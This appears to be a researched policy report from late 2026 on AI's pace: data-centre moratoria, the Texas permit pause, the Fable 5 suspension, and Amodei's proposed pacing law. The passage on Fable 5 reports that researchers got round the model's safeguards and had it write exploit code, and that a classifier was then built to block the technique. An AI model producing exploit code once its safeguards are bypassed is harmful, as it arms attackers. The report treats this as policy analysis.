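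Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interest. Amodei published his first call for a slower pace within days. However, Anthropic had proposed a verifiable pause in June and restricted some of its training in August, so it was already moving toward a slower pace before Coxon left. His resignation may have added to the pressure, but the order of events alone does not show that it did.

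Elections have had a clearer effect, though on data centres. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned the centres, according to AdImpact figures cited by the Associated Press. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 support regulating data centres more strongly or restricting them. David Crowley, the governor-elect of Wisconsin, opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent took a harder line, then supported one.

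### Projects that opponents stopped or delayed

The best-known count of local opposition to data centers comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) gives its early totals, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) describes a record quarter. Other trackers count only cancellations. Heatmap, a climate news site, found 25 in 2025, four times as many as the year before, according to Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025*. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a count by the research firm Relae for the third quarter of 2026.

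| Period | Tracker | What it counted | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | Data Center Watch | 6 blocked, 10 delayed | 16 | $64 billion |
| March to June 2025 | Data Center Watch | 8 blocked, 9 delayed | 17 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| All of 2025 | Heatmap | Cancelled | 25 | 4.7 GW |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
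| July to September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Opposition clearly grew, from 396 active groups at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Data Center Watch figures reported by Fortune (2026). But Data Center Watch relies on news reports, legal filings and social media, so it finds more conflict when journalists pay more attention. There were also more projects to oppose. The projects the tracker counted in early 2026 were smaller, averaging about $1.7 billion, compared with $3.3 billion in 2025. The rows shouldn't be added together, because a "delayed" project may only have to wait out a 180-day moratorium, while a cancelled one is gone from that site.

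Relae found that local governments formally refused seven of its 16 projects, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew five. Many of these projects might have failed anyway. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), Rystad Energy expects only 121 GW of the 300 GW that developers have announced for 2027 to 2030 to come online in that period, because it considers much of the rest speculative.

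### What residents object to

In 2025, Peter Hubbard won a seat on the commission that regulates Georgia's electric utility. He told WIRED that voters worried most about affordability, closely followed by data centres, which they said used up water, electricity and land while paying hardly any tax. Clayton Tucker, who won the race for Texas agriculture commissioner a year later, told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere feared for their water. Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* also lists noise and the small benefit to local economies as concerns.

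Polls also show more opposition to a nearby data centre than to data centres in general. In an Ipsos poll from June 2026, 59% of respondents said they would actively oppose one within 10 miles of their home, according to Hector at TechRadar. Industrial Info Resources (2026) reports that in some national polls as many as seven in ten people oppose one in their community, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. Concern about AI rose by only two points in Pew's polling over the same period, so growing fear of AI can't explain most of the growth in opposition to data centres.

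The difference matters for the pace of AI because developers can pay to meet many of these objections. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, wants data centres to cover their own costs and supply their own power and water, according to Scripps News' *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing* (2026). Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, requires new projects to win local approval and show how they will pay for their power. From January, Virginia will make large customers sign up for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt.

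The collateral for a 1 GW campus is up to $1.5 billion, far less than the cost of building and equipping it. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) estimates that the projects begun so far in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion. Developers started 38 GW in the latest twelve months, which implies a cost of at least $26 billion per gigawatt. A company with a customer for its computing power can probably afford the collateral. Rystad Energy expects such terms to last longer than the moratoria and to burden speculative projects most.

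### Local and state moratoria

American local governments adopted more than 300 temporary or permanent bans on data centres between 2023 and June 2026, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Some places now act before anyone has proposed a project (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

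New York introduced the first statewide moratorium. Its legislature voted in June 2026 for a one-year halt on permits for data centres that draw more than 20 MW. According to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*, Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the bill and instead issued a narrower executive order in July. Developers have challenged other moratoria in court, leading several local governments to withdraw or replace theirs.

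In November, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won at least 36, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. In Piqua, Ohio, about 67% supported a measure aimed at Meta's planned 1.4 GW campus, and voters also removed the mayor. The measures directly affect only 1.6 to 1.9 GW of planned capacity, counting projects of known size. Their indirect effect could be larger if officials elsewhere become afraid to approve data centres.

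### The Texas pause

Texas has 88.4 GW of planned data centres, more than a fifth of the national total. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott announced a pause on new projects until the state had audited them. ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, stopped approving new connections for large data centres.

ERCOT's hold has some large gaps, because it applies only to new approvals and doesn't cover a campus that generates all of its own electricity. About half of the planned capacity in Texas is meant to get at least some of its power from on-site generation. In September the state's environmental regulator closed much of this gap when it stopped issuing data centres the air permits that gas plants need and the stormwater permits that every project needs. It resumed issuing them on 17 November, two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for re-election. The hold on grid connections remained.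 ERCOT's audit report was due by 10 December, and the state utility regulator was due to meet a week later.

Gina Hinojosa, the incoming Democratic governor, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections for Texans. Republicans still control the state Senate, so she will need their agreement. Developers have two months to prepare, and Rystad Energy thinks some will apply for stormwater permits early to clear land before the pause begins.

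### How much capacity is at risk

Estimates of how much planned American capacity is exposed to politics after the midterms depend on which states are counted. The National puts 37% in states where Democrats took the governorship from Republicans. Cleanview finds 41% in the nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause, and Rystad finds 77% in all states that will have a Democratic governor. These figures show where companies plan to build, but not how much of that construction a pause would prevent.

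Analysts who checked individual projects found much smaller effects. SemiAnalysis examined the 21 GW of data center capacity planned in areas with local moratoria and concluded that the moratoria would probably delay only three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The other moratoria didn't cover the projects' sites or the permits they needed, or came at the wrong time to affect them. Rystad weights each project by how likely it is to go ahead, and finds that only 16% of the capacity it expects still needs approval.

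| Estimate | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planned in nine states with a pause promised or in force (Cleanview) | 158.6 GW | 41% of all plans |
| Delayed by local moratoria, without the Texas permit pause (SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware) | 2.3 GW | 11% of plans in those areas |
| Delayed if Texas pauses until new rules apply in September 2027 (Rystad Energy) | About 3 GW | 2.5% of expected additions in 2027–30 |
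| The same, if agencies then take six to eight months to issue approvals | About 7 GW | 6% |
| Delayed if the pauses last another year | Over 10 GW | Over 8% |

In the last case, the United States would have about 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. Rystad expects developers to add about 49 GW over 2029 and 2030, so the 7 GW shortfall equals about three and a half months of construction. It expects most of the delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030. AI companies could also reserve the computing power they have for training their best models, which would further reduce the effect on the most advanced AI.

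Ordinary construction problems delay far more. Rystad thinks they will push nearly a third of the capacity it expects in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late, and mentioned shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes a similar claim about the United States and traces it to an article about Chinese electrical parts.

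Satellite images show a brief slowdown. Cleanview found that developers began building 8.4 GW between July and September, 28% less than in the previous quarter, which had set a record. The Texas pause may have contributed, since it began in the middle of that period. But October was the second-biggest month so far, with 4.6 GW, and three buildings accounted for more than a third of that. When single buildings are this large, a few late starts can be enough to cause a quarterly fall.

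The delays could affect some developers more than others. All of OpenAI's planned projects are in states whose new governors supported a pause during the campaign. But one of the large buildings started in October is for Anthropic in West Virginia, which had no election for governor. A long pause might therefore do more to change which developer leads than to slow the development of the best models.

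### Where rejected projects go

Daniel Aldrich of Northeastern University, who studies fights over unpopular facilities, says developers who meet organised resistance relocate instead of giving up. They don't always have to move. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began within weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Developers also have other states to choose from, since candidates who supported moratoria lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama.

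No one knows how many rejected projects move to another site. Trackers count sites, so they record a data centre that moves to the next county as one cancellation and one unrelated new project. Some developers also propose the same data centre in several places but intend to build only one, so they may lose nothing if one site is refused. Even a successful move takes time, because the developer needs new land, permits and a grid connection.

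A national moratorium on new data centres would stop developers from avoiding local moratoria by building elsewhere in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for one in December 2025 to give democracy "a chance to catch up" with what he described as an unregulated sprint to develop AI. His bill of March 2026 would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House of Representatives in June. Unlike most local moratoria, the bill is explicitly about AI itself.

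Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) quotes Alexander Berger, who runs the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, as objecting that companies would build about the same capacity abroad, which would only weaken the United States. Holly Elmore of the campaign group Pause AI replied that anyone who believes AI could end humanity should welcome not building it immediately. Berger may be right in the long run, but moving that much capacity would probably take years, because other countries would also need power, chips and construction workers. The bill is unlikely to become law soon, because Trump supports data centres and can veto it even after the Democrats take control of Congress.

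## Are governments slowing the frontier or speeding it up?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter that forced one of the strongest AI models off the market, then withdrew the restrictions 18 days later. No government has announced that it stopped a company from training a model, and most laws that apply to frontier developers only require them to disclose what they are doing. Many of the same governments are also trying to speed up AI development and adoption.

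### What each measure can do

Governments can influence the pace of AI development by requiring developers to disclose information, delaying or withdrawing a model's release, stopping a training run, or restricting inputs such as chips. Disclosure doesn't slow development by itself, though it may lead officials or the public to act. Developers can keep using an unreleased model for research, so stopping training runs or restricting inputs would do more to slow progress.

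The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power over frontier models than the American state laws do. Since August 2025, developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the Commission can't stop a company in California from training one.

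An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Those duties concern how people use AI, so the postponement helps adoption more than it changes frontier developers' work.

California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't give officials the power to block a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe their new frontier models and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets up an Office of AI Transparency. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) contrasts this office with the White House's opposition to new regulators. Illinois passed its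 own law, SB 315, in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes all three as transparency laws and says Anthropic helped pass them.

California's law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. Some may still qualify because the law also counts computing power used in later fine-tuning. But a fixed threshold will miss more models as training becomes more efficient.

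On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

Export controls on chips, which mainly target China, slow Chinese developers and, if anything, leave more chips for American ones. The United States has barred sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Biden administration also planned to cap sales to many other countries, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025 because it "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its better chips to approved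 Chinese customers. Even so, Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August 2026 sales forecast.

| Measure | What it can do to the pace | Binding? | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Inform; delay or withdraw a release | Yes | Anyone offering a model in the EU |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mainly inform | Yes; New York's from January 2027 | Large frontier developers |
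| White House accord, September 2026 | Inform, through auditors | No | Six American companies |
| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | Withdraw a release | Yes, for 18 days | Anthropic |
| Export controls on chips | Restrict inputs | Yes | Mainly Chinese developers |
| Amodei's proposed law | All four, depending on its final form | Not yet a bill | American frontier developers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stop training | Not passed | American frontier developers |

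### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and went on general sale. Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad.

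Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Customers could still use the company's other models.

The concern was hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got round Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, produced the same code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but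 it named the rival models it used, so others could try to repeat the test.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later defended the order. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

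The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. This second letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also rejects harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to such commitments.

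### Did the government have the authority?

The letter cited two legal provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence if its exports might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China.

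Applying such a control to an AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The regulation it relied on concerns military intelligence in named countries, which makes it an odd basis for excluding every foreigner.

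Harvard Law Review makes a related objection. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. The government could reply that answers are enough, because a rival can train its own model on them. But the rules already exclude a similar case, sharing a program's object code (the version that a machine runs), even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

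On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter from Congress questioning this new use of export controls. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. A week later the department withdrew it. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) warns that the dispute ended without settling the wider policy.

The suspension may be the clearest case of a state halting a frontier release, but it probably had little effect on frontier progress. It didn't prohibit training, and METR's evaluators learned that Anthropic finished another model in July. The ban on foreign staff came closest to slowing research, because they could not legally use the company's best models for two weeks. The government worried about what hackers would do with the model, and there is no sign it feared losing control of the AI itself.

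The episode may have a more lasting effect on how companies release models, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its best product within ninety minutes will find it hard to refuse a request to delay a release by a few weeks. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced that it was offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation of this kind. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

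The Estonian site AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had raised the issue of technological sovereignty, and mentioned his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. Cutting off foreign users may slow them briefly, but it also gives other countries a reason to fund their own AI.

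### Washington's case for speed

Trump has repeatedly refused to slow AI down. In late September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for a slower pace, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. His administration's main legislative aim has been to limit state regulation. A December 2025 executive order created an AI Litigation Task Force, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for a national law.

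The framework recommends that Congress create no new federal body to regulate AI. It would simplify permits for power plants at data centres, open federal datasets to AI developers, and let companies test products under relaxed rules. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026) defends it against the charge that it offers companies immunity. States could still enforce general laws, including those on liability for harm, and would keep control of zoning for AI infrastructure. The framework would therefore leave many local data-centre moratoria in place, although these affect the supply of computing power more directly than any state law on frontier models.

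Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, argues that caution can make AI less safe. If laws about remote disasters keep laboratories from training and releasing models, he reasons, developers can't run the experiments that would show them how to reduce the risks. He also wants Congress to reward smaller firms for using AI, so that the benefits don't go only to states and companies that already use it. His argument about experiments would be strong against a law that stopped training, but it is much weaker against the state laws, which mostly require reports from companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

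Chilson credits Trump's policies with nearly $3 trillion of investment in AI and related technology. Most of that is private money, and companies would probably have spent much of it under any president. Direct public spending is much smaller. Trump's Genesis Mission connects government supercomputers and scientific data for AI research, but it doesn't pay for frontier developers' training runs. Britain's £1.1 billion is about 0.2% of the capital expenditure four American companies planned for 2026. Governments affect the pace more through permits, chip sales and decisions not to regulate than through spending.

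### China's push for adoption and control

Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI than on reaching superintelligence first. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan targets adoption rates above 70% for intelligent devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and above 90% by 2030. Under the plan, the state takes responsibility for speeding up adoption, whereas American developers mostly have to persuade customers one by one.

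The Chinese government also controls which AI services reach the public. Under rules from 2023, a company must assess the security of a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and register it with the authorities, before offering it to people in mainland China. Officials check political content as well as safety. The rules exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public, so, much like the European Commission's powers, they restrict release but not training. In July 2026, further rules took effect for AI services that imitate human companions. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable their humanlike custom agents in response.

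Chinese officials also discuss loss of control. The second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists loss of control as a risk and makes preventing it a guiding principle. But the framework is guidance and doesn't limit how capable a model may become.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune, and the two sides agreed to hold the next exchange by November. The announcements included no limits on training, but an incident channel could make such limits easier to agree on later because each government would learn what the other considers dangerous. For now, rivalry with China remains one of the main arguments in Washington against slowing down,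 although Chinese policy contains more controls on release than American policy.

### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models like aircraft, requiring tests by qualified outsiders and having the power to block a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations for a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic proposed reviewing these thresholds every year and eventually replacing them with measures of capability.

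By September, Amodei thought AI was advancing too fast for that to be enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower growth in capabilities, while promising that "Progress will still seem fast". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, turns that proposal into five principles for a federal law.

The first principle would require developers to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, not only before releasing it, and to disclose serious incidents. The second would require tests by a government agency or organisations it licenses. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the plan, the government could then block internal training and use as well as commercial release, if it followed a defined procedure. The third would place outside evaluators inside the companies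 with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors have at banks.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. The fifth principle would slow capability growth more directly. UA.News describes two versions, in which the law could either limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable or forbid them to train or use models above certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second, with an agency setting the levels.

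The main change from the June proposal is that the government could intervene while a model was still inside the company. None of the other measures in force in the United States or Europe clearly allows this.

Some members of Congress want to go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

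### What a 75-day wait would cost

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that a developer completes a new model every 120 days. Research runs at 2 times its speed without AI when researchers can use the newest model, and at 1.5 times with the previous one. Without a waiting period, the average speed is 2. With a wait of 75 days, researchers use the old model for 75 days and the new one for the remaining 45, so the average is

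(75 × 1.5 + 45 × 2) / 120 ≈ 1.69.

Progress is then about 16% slower. More generally, if the wait is *w* days, the cycle *T* days, and the speeds with the old and new models are *v*₁ and *v*₂, the proportion of speed lost is

(*w*/*T*) × (1 − *v*₁/*v*₂).

The loss depends heavily on how much better the new model is at research. The table keeps the 120-day cycle and varies the other numbers.

| Speed with old and new model | 60-day wait | 75-day wait | 90-day wait |
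|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 2 | 2.5% slower | 3% slower | 4% slower |
| 1.5 and 2 | 12.5% slower | 16% slower | 19% slower |
| 2 and 10 | 40% slower | 50% slower | 60% slower |

This is why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It slows research only slightly while AI mostly assists people, but much more if each model makes research several times faster than the last. Even in the bottom row, though, research with a 75-day wait runs five times as fast as it would without AI, so the rule would restrain an acceleration but not prevent it.

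The example keeps the cycle at 120 days, but slower research would also delay the next model. If each model requires a fixed amount of research, the cycle grows to about 139 days and the average loss falls to about 14%. But the cycle could also be shorter than 120 days. Anthropic was finishing a model about every six weeks in the summer and autumn of 2026. If each of those models counted as significantly more powerful, a 75-day wait would leave capabilities researchers two models behind most of the time.

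### Can officials enforce it?

A regulator can see whether a company has released a model much more easily than who uses it inside the company and for what. The exception for safety work makes this harder still. If a new model helps safety researchers find flaws in a reward system, for example, the same finding may help their colleagues train a more capable successor. Evaluators inside the company could inspect records of which projects use which model. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had such access to new Claude models since mid-October. Mowshowitz doubts, however, that any developer will give outsiders everything an employee can see.

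Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, more fundamentally, that judging models one at a time can't work, because neither scientists nor officials know how to tell reliably how dangerous a model will become. A licence might then reassure the public while companies continued as before. This objection is weaker against the waiting period than against the tests, since the wait applies whatever the test results show. The wait allows time to study the model, although this helps only if people can learn something from studying it.

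Others consider the wait far too short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The table above supports his view. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) ridicules the 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted for itself and considers a case in which six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while six under Amodei's proposed law would add a total of 12 to 18 months, and the agency could lengthen that delay.

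### Would rivals go ahead?

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) collects reactions from people who expect competitors to carry on. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Such competition is a good objection to Anthropic slowing down alone, but a poor one to a federal law, which would bind Google too.

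An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If the wait slowed American research by 16% and Chinese developers kept up the earlier American pace, the lead would shrink by about two months a year. At that rate a six-month lead, close to ChinaTalk's estimate, would last about three years. It would last longer if part of Chinese progress depends on copying American models. The lead would shrink much faster if AI begins to multiply the speed of research, since a wait that halves American progress would use up a six-month lead in a year.

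### Should officials have this power?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but ignores the officials who could switch it off. The Fable 5 order supports this worry because it came without a technical explanation, had a doubtful legal basis, and addressed a weakness that older models apparently shared. Reason also reports that earlier in 2026 the administration tried to compel certain outputs from Anthropic and designated the company a supply chain risk when it refused.

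The Commerce Department acted in June without any law written for AI. Amodei's June proposal would have allowed the government to block a model only over four named risks, and only after an outside assessment. It also included protection against political favouritism. A statute with such limits would give a company better grounds for appeal than a letter about exports, but it couldn't guarantee good judgement. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information they need, and evaluators inside the companies are partly meant to supply it.

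Hot Air argues that those outside evaluators would be Anthropic's associates, because Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruism movement have funded so much of AI safety. Many people in the field do have such ties, and few people without them have the skills to evaluate AI systems. A licensing agency could exclude evaluators with a financial interest, though that might leave it with too few in the early years.

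Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for its proposals. The only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, the draft that leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. To test this, he suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

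Such a bill has a better chance in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, and in his framework he asks Congress not to create the kind of agency that could set Amodei's thresholds. Congress could have an existing body such as CAISI set them, but CAISI is part of the department that suspended Fable 5.
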